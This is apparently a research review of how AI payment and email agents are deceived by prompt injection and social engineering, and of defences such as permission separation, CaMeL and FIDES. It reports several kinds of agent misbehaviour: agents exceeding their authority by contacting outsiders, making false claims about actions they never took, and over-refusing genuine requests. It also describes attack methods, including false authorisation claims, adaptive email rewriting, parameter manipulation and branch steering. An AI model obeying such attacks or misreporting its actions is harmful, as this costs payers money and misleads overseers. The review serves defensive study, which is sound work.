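The score also depends on what counts as success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) compares a strict count, which includes only attacks where the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed count, which also includes failed attempts. The operator's instructions affect the score too. With AgentDojo's default instructions, no attack in the reported trials succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. But the agent often put off financial actions when the user's request left out details, so some attacks may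 have failed only because it did nothing. The researchers therefore told the agent that it had enough information to act.

### Current scores on the banking tasks

Plain injected commands now rarely work. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested them with AgentDojo's tools, including those for sending money and changing scheduled payments. The commands succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on every model except Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, where the rate was 13.4%.

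*aiAuthZ* (2026) ran a standard AgentDojo attack on two 2026 models, with 20 banking pairs for each, and the attack never succeeded. With so few pairs, an attack with a true success rate of 14% against a model would still have about a 5% chance of never succeeding. The models weren't entirely immune, though. When the researcher added a gateway that blocked forbidden actions, it stopped seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker. Some were payments, and others would have redirected scheduled payments to the attacker's account.

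A newer attack in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) was much more successful. On the banking tasks, it succeeded 58% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 65% against both GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and 89% against Qwen3 235B. These are mostly older or openly available models, so the rates may not apply to the best current ones. The attack succeeded without the agent mentioning it to the user in 17% to 44% of banking trials. These rates are lower partly because payments often produce confirmations that the agent may report. A user who learns of the payment this way could try to recall it.

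### Changing the action or changing the account number

In most of these tests, the attacker wants the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, calls this "action switching". It uses "parameter manipulation" for attacks in which the agent uses the right tool but fills in a wrong value, such as a fraudulent account number.

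If the city asks its agent to summarise the furniture firm's $48,000 invoice and the agent sends a payment, the attacker has switched the action. The attacker has manipulated a parameter if the city asks the agent to pay the invoice and it pays the right amount to the wrong account.

The second case closely resembles a fraudulent bank-detail change. The debt is real, the amount matches the purchase order, and the city wanted to pay. A safeguard that checks only whether the agent may send payments would allow this one. The main difference is that the attacker interferes with how the agent reads the number, while an ordinary fraudster can simply give a false one.

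Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with both types of attack and tested eight defences on it. The stronger defences, which restrict or check the agent's actions, cut action switching to nearly zero, but against parameter manipulation they did little better than no defence at all. With one of them, Progent, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of its legitimate tasks. The only model tested was GPT-4o mini, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about current models. The weakness in the defences isn't specific to that model, because permission to use the payment tool doesn't establish that the account number is correct.

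AgentDojo's low scores are weak evidence about parameter manipulation. *AutoDojo* classes 11 of the 16 banking tasks as "param-open", apparently because the user leaves some value for the agent to find. But *Render Before Reading* points out that the attacker's goals are separate tool calls unrelated to the user's task. A model could refuse all of them and still copy a wrong account number into a payment the user requested.

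### Tests on real email agents

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study since updated with newer models, tested attacks on agents that read and send email. The attacker could only send the victim an email. The study used four software frameworks for building agents and six language models. The attacks had four goals: forwarding private messages, sending phishing emails, giving the user a false answer, and deleting messages or filling the mailbox with drafts.

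Simple attacks that told the agent to drop its task succeeded in 4.6% to 8.1% of trials. The researchers then tried emails that misrepresented the state of the mailbox, so that the harmful action looked like necessary maintenance. These succeeded in 353 of 480 trials (73.5%). The rate ranged from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek V3.2, with GPT-5.2 at 72.5%.

The false answers are the most relevant to payments, because a clerk might ask an assistant for a supplier's account number, as in Zenity's Copilot demonstration. They also had the highest success rate, at 79%. One example was a fake bill notice with a payment link.

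Of the 127 attacks that failed, 25 failed because the agent carried out the action incompletely or incorrectly, not because it used good judgement. A more capable agent might have completed some of those actions. In another 12 failed attacks, the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation.

The researchers also tested 63 real email applications, using their own accounts and invented data. They kept trying until the agent forwarded a private billing message to an outsider. Every application did so with each of the six models, after an average of 1.84 attempts. Only six of the applications required a person to confirm sensitive actions. None of these tests involved changing a supplier record or making a payment, but forwarded bills are useful to a fraudster.

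### Business emails that differ by one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, used language models to generate 4,200 pairs of business emails, including invoice and payment follow-ups and supplier correspondence. The emails in each pair were almost identical, but the malicious one falsely claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to act, while the harmless one invited an automated reply.

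The researchers either allowed the agent to reply to emails or asked it only to summarise them. When asked only to summarise, it should have sent nothing, but Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the malicious emails and 49.8% of the harmless ones. The false claim therefore added only about four percentage points, and the larger problem was that the model did more than the user asked. A version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

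Two prompt injection filters could barely tell malicious emails from harmless ones. The researchers measured how often each filter rated a random malicious email as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.50, and the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. The test was deliberately hard because the paired emails had to match closely in length, tone and vocabulary.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the original malicious emails much better, replying to only 0.67% of them. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote new emails and revised them after each failure, making up to 45 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, usually because the agent mistook the sender's claim of approval for the user's own words. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time.

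In these tests, an attack succeeded if the agent sent an unauthorised email. Models may be more careful with payments. The agent also had instructions to act directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, so a more cautious setup might resist more attacks.

Agents can also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In another experiment, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to write to an outside contact, which it wasn't allowed to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. An explicit rule that outside messages needed approval cut these rates to 12% and 0%.

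### The argument that no agent can resist every attack

David C doubts that prompt injection can be eliminated, because language models don't separate instructions from data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument would apply even to a model that separated them perfectly. It has four premises, which a change of bank details can illustrate.

1. Whether an action is appropriate can depend on facts outside the message. Updating the furniture firm's account is right if the firm has changed banks and wrong if a criminal wrote the email.
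2. An attacker can supply false statements that would justify the action if they were true.
3. In some cases the agent can't check those statements, so the honest request and the fraudulent one look exactly the same to it.
4. An agent that receives identical information in two cases must act with the same probability in both.

Suppose the agent accepts such requests with probability *p*, whether they are fraudulent or honest. It then wrongly carries out a fraudulent request with probability *p* and wrongly blocks an honest one with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one must be 50% or more. For example, an agent that accepts 10% of such requests carries out 10% of the frauds and blocks 90% of the honest changes.

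The mathematics is sound, but the third premise doesn't hold everywhere. For example, a callback to the furniture firm would distinguish the two requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that a trusted check removes the problem, and they don't claim to prove that indistinguishable cases exist in every system. They reply that attackers can invent endless situations, while each check covers only some of them. This is a good reason to doubt that a general-purpose assistant can ever be fully safe. It is less persuasive for bank-detail changes, because the payer knows in advance which claim to check.

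Wu and colleagues built a safeguard that compared claims about the mailbox with the email provider's records and checked whether the proposed action fitted the user's task. None of the 480 tailored attacks succeeded against it. However, they had designed the safeguard for this attack, and a different attack might get past it.

Another objection is that the two errors aren't equally serious. Blocking an honest bank change until someone makes a call may delay a payment, while accepting a fraudulent one could lose the company $48,000. A company can set *p* at zero for unverified changes and accept the delays. It follows from the argument that such a company must give up some automation, but not that it must lose money.

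### What the developers report

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect prompt injection and 99.99% against direct attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the first figure is the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 29 in every 1,000 indirect attacks succeeded.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8 (figures from the system card, the safety report published with the models, as cited by Digital Applied, 2026). In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. However, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that release, identifies accepting unverifiable claims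 of authorisation as a relative weakness. For payment fraud, that weakness may matter more than obedience to hidden commands.

Google doesn't appear to have published a comparable rate for Gemini 4. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which is based on business tasks, is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses.

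OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, and the 0.41% figure is for coding rather than email, so these results can't be ranked against each other. Both companies have since released newer models.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

A fixed test uses attacks written in advance. A repeated test gives the attacker several tries and may count the scenario as a success if any of them works. In an adaptive test, the attacker also uses earlier failures to improve the next attempt. The published results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much the type of test matters.

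| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Type of attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original emails with false claims of authority (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Fixed | 0.67% |
| Simplest injected commands (Wu and colleagues) | Fixed | 1.25% |
| Emails tailored to email agents (Wu and colleagues) | Fixed | 57.5% |
| Tailored emails against 63 real applications (Wu and colleagues) | Repeated until one worked, 2.4 attempts on average | 100% |
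| Emails revised after each failure (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian) | Adaptive, up to 45 attempts | 96.7% |

The goals differ between rows, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole range. The 100% means that the researchers eventually succeeded against all 63 applications, but they needed 151 attempts, so only about 42% of individual attempts worked.

Anthropic's 0.41% is hard to interpret because the tests behind it allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.41% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If 0.41% were instead the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model would be far safer.

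The number of hostile messages a company receives matters as much as the success rate. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 hostile messages would produce 10 successes on average. If the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But copies of the same email sent to the same agent aren't independent, so the actual number of successes could be zero or several hundred. Attackers would also abandon emails that failed and reuse those that worked, so the rate could rise well above 1%.

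## Do agents recognise a plausible lie, and do they check it?

A fraudster who wants an agent to change a supplier's account number may need only a believable lie, with no hidden instructions. An agent can resist the lie by suspecting it, or by checking it with someone who knows the truth. Two benchmarks from late 2026 suggest that several leading models recognise most false emails, that some cheaper or older models recognise almost none, and that agents of all kinds rarely check. Both benchmarks mostly cover other frauds, so they are better evidence about agents' general habits than about how often an agent would accept a false account number.

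### Old phishing emails and new ones

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested language models as inbox assistants. Each agent received an email's sender, subject, text and links, and chose an action such as reporting or archiving the email, replying, clicking a link or providing information. It could also draft a reply. The agents had no working mailbox, so the researchers scored only these choices and drafts.

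An agent counted as detecting a phishing email if it reported, archived or ignored the email, or unsubscribed. It counted as complying if it chose to click a link or provide information, or drafted an unsafe reply. A harmless reply asking the sender for more details would count as neither. Agents also had no way to hold a request and phone someone to check it.

The researchers first used phishing emails from public collections, most of which date from the 2000s. All six agents detected every email as phishing and complied with none. This is weak evidence of how they would handle current fraud, because the emails are old and the models may have seen them in training.

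The results changed with newly written emails, which resembled ordinary workplace messages and asked for passwords or access keys. Each agent received its own tailored set.

| Agent | Phishing emails detected | Phishing emails complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |

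GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the emails but complied with few, so an agent that fails to recognise a lie doesn't always act on it. But according to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, some models that identify phishing websites almost perfectly when asked can still carry out the scam when they work as agents with email, a browser and stored passwords.

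Claude Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the six agents. It also detected every email tailored to the other five and complied with none. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected only 64% of the emails tailored to Qwen3.7-Plus.

Tan and colleagues then tested nine more agents on a general set of persuasive emails. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max each detected under 10% of the emails and complied with over 45%. Most of these four are small or older models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected every email and complied with none. The weak results still matter because a company that processes thousands of invoices has a reason to choose a cheap model.

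Each set contained only 11 or 12 phishing emails. For two of the four weak agents, "over 45%" means 5 emails out of 11, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 77%. An agent with a perfect score on 12 emails could still have a true miss rate of up to about 22%. Claude Sonnet 5's result is more reliable because it covers about 70 emails. Three of the weak agents also detected no more than 27% of the emails in any of six other sets, so their failure was probably not specific to one batch. GPT-5 mini's results varied more, with detection rates between 9% and 67%.

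### Messages that continue existing work

Tan and colleagues examined persuasion techniques in 180 emails and found that agents more often missed emails that presented the request as part of existing work or as something the recipient had already agreed to do. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents were less likely to miss emails that pressed for urgent action (−0.20) or invoked authority (−0.15).

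A small follow-up test supports this pattern. GPT-5.4 detected 3 of 12 emails that referred to existing work, 7 of 12 when the researchers removed those references, and all 12 when they used authority and urgency instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 8, 11 and 12 in the same three conditions.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) found a larger effect in one small model, Qwen3-4B. The model had agreed to help prepare a briefing, and another agent then wanted it to release the briefing without the user's approval. The model requested the release in 26 of 60 cases, and in 58 of 60 when the other agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason. Claims of authority made no observed difference, but in that part of the experiment the model requested unapproved actions every time even without them, so the rate could not have risen.

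Appeals to authority did work in AgentBait, a test of software agents that operate a web browser for a user. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built web pages with deceptive steps and tested five such agents, all using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agents took the harmful step in 67.5% of trials on average. Steps that seemed to belong to the user's task succeeded 76.0% of the time, impersonation of a trusted party 75.8%, and urgency 62.6%, though urgency was the most effective lure against one agent, at 83%. All three studies found agents vulnerable to requests that appear to continue existing work, but their results on authority differ, perhaps because newer models are less susceptible to it.

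A criminal who controls the furniture firm's mailbox can write in a thread where the order, the earlier messages and the invoice are all real. The *AgentPhishing* emails only mentioned earlier work, and an agent that could search past correspondence might have found no trace of it. In a hijacked thread, the search would find the earlier messages and make the request look more genuine. A request to change bank details is also more ordinary than a request for a password. Both differences suggest that agents could do worse against a hijacked supplier than in this test. But a payer can tell its agent to treat every bank change as unverified, however natural the email seems.

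### Whether agents check when they can

An agent that can't recognise a lie may still expose it by asking the right person. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. The agents were personal assistants that could send money, look up contacts, make calls and search the web, all in simulated applications. GPT-5.4 played a scammer who messaged the agent and adapted to its replies. In one scenario, the scammer posed as the owner's mother and asked for a series of payments towards a hospital emergency. An attack counted as successful if the agent made an unauthorised payment or gave away login details.

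The researchers designed the benchmark's 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, with advice from anti-fraud specialists. They tested eleven models, but tested GPT-6 only in Chinese. Attack success in Chinese ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. In English it ranged from 38.8% for Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% for Seed 2.0. Results varied considerably by language. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 18.1% of the Chinese tasks and 43.1% of the English ones, while Gemini 3.1 did better in English than in Chinese.

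The standard instructions told every agent to verify suspicious requests through independent channels before acting. In Chinese, the agents tested the scammer's claims at an average of only 14.5% of the points in the conversation where they could have, and no agent exceeded 32%. The English average works out at 14.8%.

The tasks have four levels of difficulty.

| Level | What the scammer knows | What the agent learns if it checks |
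|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing about the owner | The truth. The real mother answers and says she is fine |
| 2 | Basic facts, such as relatives' names | The truth |
| 3 | Detailed records, such as recent payments and medical results | Nothing. Contacts don't answer and searches find no record |
| 4 | The same detailed records | A lie. An accomplice answers and confirms the story |

Attacks succeeded much more often at level 3, when the verification channels closed. He et al. conclude that open channels are the main defence. They may be right, but the scammer also knows much more at level 3 and usually works through five to eight steps instead of one to three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closing the channels. Levels 3 and 4 are easier to compare because level 4 adds an accomplice without changing what the scammer knows. The effect of the accomplice varied between models.

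An agent that can't reach anyone at level 3 could wait, though waiting seems riskier when a relative is supposedly in hospital than when an invoice is due.

### When the check itself misleads

Some agents at level 4 contacted the owner's family, heard the accomplice confirm the story, and became more confident that it was true. In one English task, DeepSeek v4 tried all five available channels to verify a family medical emergency, but every answer it got was false. It sent $6,550 in six payments and never identified the fraud.

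In the Chinese tasks, DeepSeek v4 made 31.6% of the possible checks, more than any other model, but scammers still succeeded against it 75.0% of the time. GPT-6 made 13.8% and had the lowest attack success rate. So the models that resisted best did so mainly by refusing. These results don't show that checking is useless, because half the tasks were at levels where no honest answer was available.

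At level 4 the accomplices even control the contacts saved in the owner's phone. A criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox usually controls less, but the mailbox is enough if the agent can send email and can't make phone calls.

Agents can also verify a claim through the wrong channel when they have a better one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a researcher who emailed two agents while pretending to be Andy, a person they knew. The email claimed that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. Both agents recognised the attempt at manipulation and refused, but they confirmed their suspicion by messaging the Discord account that the email said had been stolen. They reached the right answer because the story was false, but if an impostor had controlled the account, they would have received the same reassurance.

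A payables agent could make this mistake if a supplier reported that its email had been hacked and the agent emailed the old address to check.

An agent that knows who sent a message still needs to check what the message claims. When Boots showed Qwen3-4B where each report had come from, its violation rate under attack rose from 47.5% to 76.25%. The rate fell to 15% when the model received instructions to check the evidence and the permissions, along with the results of a trusted check on the evidence. The test can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the results.

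### The price of caution

An agent that refused every request would never pay a scammer, but it would be useless, so He and colleagues also gave ten of the models genuine requests from real contacts, with every verification channel available and accurate. The table shows selected results from the Chinese-language tests, based on 160 attacks and 40 genuine requests for each version. The "safety prompt" adds five rules, such as verifying a requester's identity before any transfer.

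| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine requests refused | Genuine requests completed | Genuine requests completed after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety prompt | 0.6% | 55.0% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 36.9% | 10.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
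| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 resisted scams partly by refusing people who were entitled to ask. Seed 2.0 did everything genuine contacts asked and never checked. The researchers did not report how GPT-6 handled genuine requests, so its low attack success rate may also come partly from refusing them.

With the safety prompt, GPT-5.4 lost only one of the 160 Chinese attack tasks, but it lost 45.0% when the scammer's messages also contained injected commands. The prompt helped less in English, where GPT-5.4 lost 16.3% of tasks without injected commands and 70.6% with them. The commands had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.6, whose losses in Chinese without the safety prompt fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, probably because the commands made the scam easier for it to recognise. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that withstands either lies or injected commands alone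 will withstand both together.

GLM-5 gained more from the safety prompt in ordinary use. It checked most genuine requests before completing them, which it had rarely done without the prompt. The researchers got a similar result by training Qwen3-8B on simulated scams. The trained model completed 77.5% of genuine requests after a check and refused 5.0%, while attack success fell from 84.3% to 38.8%. 1Password, which sells a password manager, reports that six models scored between 35% and 92% for safety in its own benchmark, and that a 1,200-word security guide cut their critical failures from 65 to 2.

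Agents also claim to have done things they haven't. One agent told a scammer that it had already called the police when it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such unfounded claims in the Chinese attack tasks, and GPT-6 made 54. With the safety prompt, GLM-5's total rose from 187 to 221 even though it lost fewer tasks, but GPT-5.4's fell from 64 to 52. A language model counted the claims, and its counts agreed fairly well with those of human reviewers.

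The agents made these false claims to the scammer, which may do no harm, but a false claim to a manager could be expensive. If an agent writes "confirmed by phone" beside a new account number, the manager may approve it without calling. WA Country Health Service's team leaders review the details of each callback. The equivalent for an agent would be a call record that the phone system produces and the agent can't write.

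*AgentPhishing* also found over-suspicion. In its general set, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 each reported five of the nine genuine emails as phishing, and Claude Opus 4.8 reported four. Nine emails are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate, and these models raised fewer false alarms on most of the other sets. But if a payables agent reported half of all genuine supplier emails, staff would soon ignore its warnings.

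### Fraudulent sellers and tiny payments

In *SEA*, the scammer usually asks for money that nobody owes. Two other benchmarks involve real purchases, so they are closer to a company's dealings with suppliers.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year. The models could buy stock from 576 suppliers, of which 152 were fraudulent. The fraudulent suppliers inflated prices, charged fees, or delivered short or defective goods. The share of order spending that went to them ranged from 0.12% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 20.11% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

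GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but 18.48% of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers, so profit was a poor guide to caution. The models approached fraudulent suppliers at similar rates and differed mainly in how often they went on to order from them. A high share of spending on fraudulent suppliers doesn't prove that a model was gullible, because the shares varied widely between runs and some of the frauds were impossible to detect before delivery. None of the frauds involved a changed bank account.

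Srivastava and Paul (2026), who work for Gordon AI, tested their own fraud-detection software in *Agentic Commerce Bench*. The software looks for fraud in agents' payments, so the test did not measure the agents' own judgement. It did no better than chance on eight of twenty types of fraud, including payee substitution, in which the payment goes to the wrong recipient. The software flagged 6% of those cases, compared with 6.5% of honest payments.

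Payee substitution resembles payment redirection, but in this benchmark the agent never sees the change. In an email fraud, the message contains the new account number, so the agent can question it. Human review is also expensive relative to the payments behind the benchmark. The median payment was $0.007, and the paper assumes that a review costs $1, about 143 times as much. A review or a phone call costs almost nothing compared with a $48,000 invoice.

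### From a simulated family emergency to a supplier's invoice

*SEA*'s findings on checking are the ones that apply best to supplier fraud. At levels 1 and 2, the agent could call a saved contact who would tell the truth, which is close to a callback on a number already on file. The agents had a calling tool and were told to verify, but they made few of the possible checks. This is a good reason not to let a payables agent decide when to call.

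In the earlier expected-loss example, the company lost an average of $86,100 a year without a callback and $17,220 with a callback that missed one false request in five. If the company left the callback to an agent that made it for only 14.5% of the false requests that had deceived it, the calls would catch 14.5% × 0.8 = 11.6% of those requests, and the other 88.4% would get through.

20 × 0.05 × 0.884 × $123,000 × 0.7 ≈ $76,100

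The company would get almost no benefit from its callback rule. This is only an illustration, because the 14.5% comes from a different task and counts individual checks.

The attack success rates transfer less well to payment redirection fraud. A sudden request for hospital money is unusual, so it gives the agent a reason to be suspicious, which an invoice from a hijacked mailbox may not. But *SEA*'s scammers had long conversations to build trust and raise their demands, while a supplier fraud may consist of one or two emails. Even the work-related tasks, which are closest to office life, don't give a stable figure, since attack success was 31.7% in Chinese and 65.0% in English.

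The simulated applications also lacked some protections that real payment systems have, such as multi-factor authentication and delays before money moves. An agent that loses money in *SEA* might only produce a bad draft at a company where a manager approves bank changes. Success also depended heavily on the quality of the deception. The human-designed Chinese scenarios succeeded against Qwen3-8B 84.3% of the time, while those designed by language models succeeded at most 31.3% of the time. The success rate in any of these tests therefore depends on the lies used as well as the agent tested.

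### Which models remain untested

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The newest models in *AgentPhishing* include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. *SEA* includes GPT-6 but has no English result for it, and it includes no Claude model later than Opus 4.6.

Newer models may well be better at detecting suspicious emails. GPT-5.4 detected 45% of the emails tailored to it, while GPT-5.6 detected all of the emails in a set written in the same way. But an agent that detects more suspicious emails would not necessarily check more often. In *SEA*'s Chinese tasks, GPT-6 made a slightly smaller share of the possible checks than the average model.

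### Are clerks any better?

Neither *AgentPhishing* nor *SEA* tested people on the messages it gave to agents, and no published experiment appears to have given accounts payable clerks and AI agents the same false bank-detail change requests. The Yooz survey of finance staff can't replace such an experiment, because it asked people to recall their own mistakes and doesn't show how many false requests they handled correctly.

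*Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a romance-scam experiment in which people installed a suspicious app 46% of the time when a bot asked them to and 18% of the time when a human scammer did. This suggests that clerks will face more persuasive lies as criminals adopt AI. It can't show whether a clerk or an agent is more likely to believe a lie, because the victims were all people.

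A fair comparison between an agent and a human clerk would give both the same emails, company records and telephone, and include enough honest requests to measure unnecessary refusals. It would also need to reproduce the clerk's normal workload, since a clerk who knows about the experiment and has only one email to consider will probably phone to check the request.

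## Which safeguards keep a deceived agent from moving money?

Training and filters make an agent harder to deceive, but some attacks still get through, so a company also needs safeguards that work after the agent has believed a false email. Most of these are ordinary software and office procedures.

### Separate permissions

The simplest safeguard is to bar the agent that reads email from editing supplier records or releasing payments. It can still extract the details of the furniture firm's $48,000 invoice and pass them on as a proposal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.

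A program with fixed rules and no language model then handles the payment. The payment tool could accept only a supplier's identifier, an invoice number and an amount, and look up the account number in the supplier record. The agent would have nowhere to enter a criminal's account number. The program would also refuse to pay any unverified account, whatever the agent had read.

The code has to check the account when the payment is sent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permission once and keep relying on the result. A payables system would have the same flaw if it checked the account when a manager approved the invoice but not on the day of payment, because somebody could edit the record in between.

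These restrictions work against both false claims and prompt injection, because the agent lacks the power that an attacker would exploit. They don't stop the agent from giving a clerk a false account number, as Copilot did in Zenity's demonstration, and the clerk may be able to make payments. They also fail if somebody wrongly marks a criminal's account as verified. The main drawback is that every genuine change of bank has to wait for a person.

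Companies may want to grant broader access to avoid that delay. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's power to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they record the actions of a trusted agent. David C suggests judging a design by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For an agent that only reads mail and drafts proposals, the worst outcome would be leaked mail or a bad proposal.

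### An account number's path through CaMeL

Information-flow control tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts how the system may use it. The best-known version for agents is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. It uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

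Suppose a clerk asks this system to pay the furniture firm's latest invoice, on which a criminal has changed the account number.

1. The planning model writes a program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and calls the payment tool. The model hasn't seen the invoice, so text in the invoice can't add steps to the program.
2. The interpreter fetches the invoice and labels its contents as untrusted.
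3. The quarantined model extracts the account number. Hidden text could make it return a different number, but, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection at this point can only alter the stored value and can't send instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter stores the number with its untrusted label.
5. The program tries to pay that number. Before the payment tool runs, the interpreter applies a policy, which is a small function containing the operator's rules. The city's policy allows payments only to trusted account numbers, so the interpreter refuses.

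If the program had taken the account number from the supplier record, the number would have had a trusted label and the money would have gone to the firm's real account.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, and define how labels combine. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, the rules are:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

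The symbol ⊔ gives the label for anything derived from both inputs. If the system copies the criminal's number into a summary that also contains the firm's real address, the whole summary is labeled untrusted.

FIDES lets its planning model see trusted data and hides the rest. It can also give the model a very limited answer about hidden text, such as a yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker might make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an account number. Operators can set different rules for different parts of a tool call. In one example from Costa and colleagues, a message may contain untrusted text but its recipient must be trusted. A payment policy could accept the invoice's reference number but not its account number. The amount also comes from the invoice, so the city would have to check it against the purchase order.

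### Security and usefulness in the tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attack counts below cover all of AgentDojo except cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| System | Successful injections | Banking tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.5% |
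| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 52.5% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, but FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the names of stored values. A better model could avoid that confusion, and FIDES did complete more tasks with OpenAI's o1, but the policies would still block the tasks they forbid.

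The zero is weaker evidence about payment redirection than it looks, because the tested policies controlled which tools the agent could call after reading untrusted data but did not check the values it entered. They could therefore miss a changed account number in a payment the user had requested, the same weakness Wang and colleagues found in other defences. FIDES can enforce a rule about account numbers, but the company has to write it.

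Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL resisted attacks on AgentDojo much better than simpler defences, with a comparatively modest reduction in completed tasks. They also found that its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In their example, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a hidden instruction, and a coordinating agent included the resulting text in its request to a messaging agent. CaMeL protected all three agents, but the messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

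A mail-reading agent that writes requests to a payment agent could cause the same failure. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version of CaMeL that passes instructions and outside data separately. On their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new version. The new version completed fewer tasks, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The tests used no policies on data, so they don't show whether the new version would reject a false account number.

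Another successor, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), adapts the design to agents that operate a computer, which retain up to 57% of their performance. It identifies "branch steering", in which false data sends the program down a path that was already in its plan. In a payables system, the plan might be to update a supplier's record if the supplier has confirmed the new account. An email that falsely claimed the supplier had confirmed the account could then trigger the update without any hidden instruction.

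Agent-Sentry, a 2026 system covered in the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), comes closer to the check that payments need. It tracks whether untrusted sources influence sensitive values in tool calls. Another survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), warns that existing tracking methods can slow agents substantially, though the delay would matter little in a weekly payment run. It also calls for principled rules on when a system may safely relax a label, and a genuine change of bank would require such a rule.

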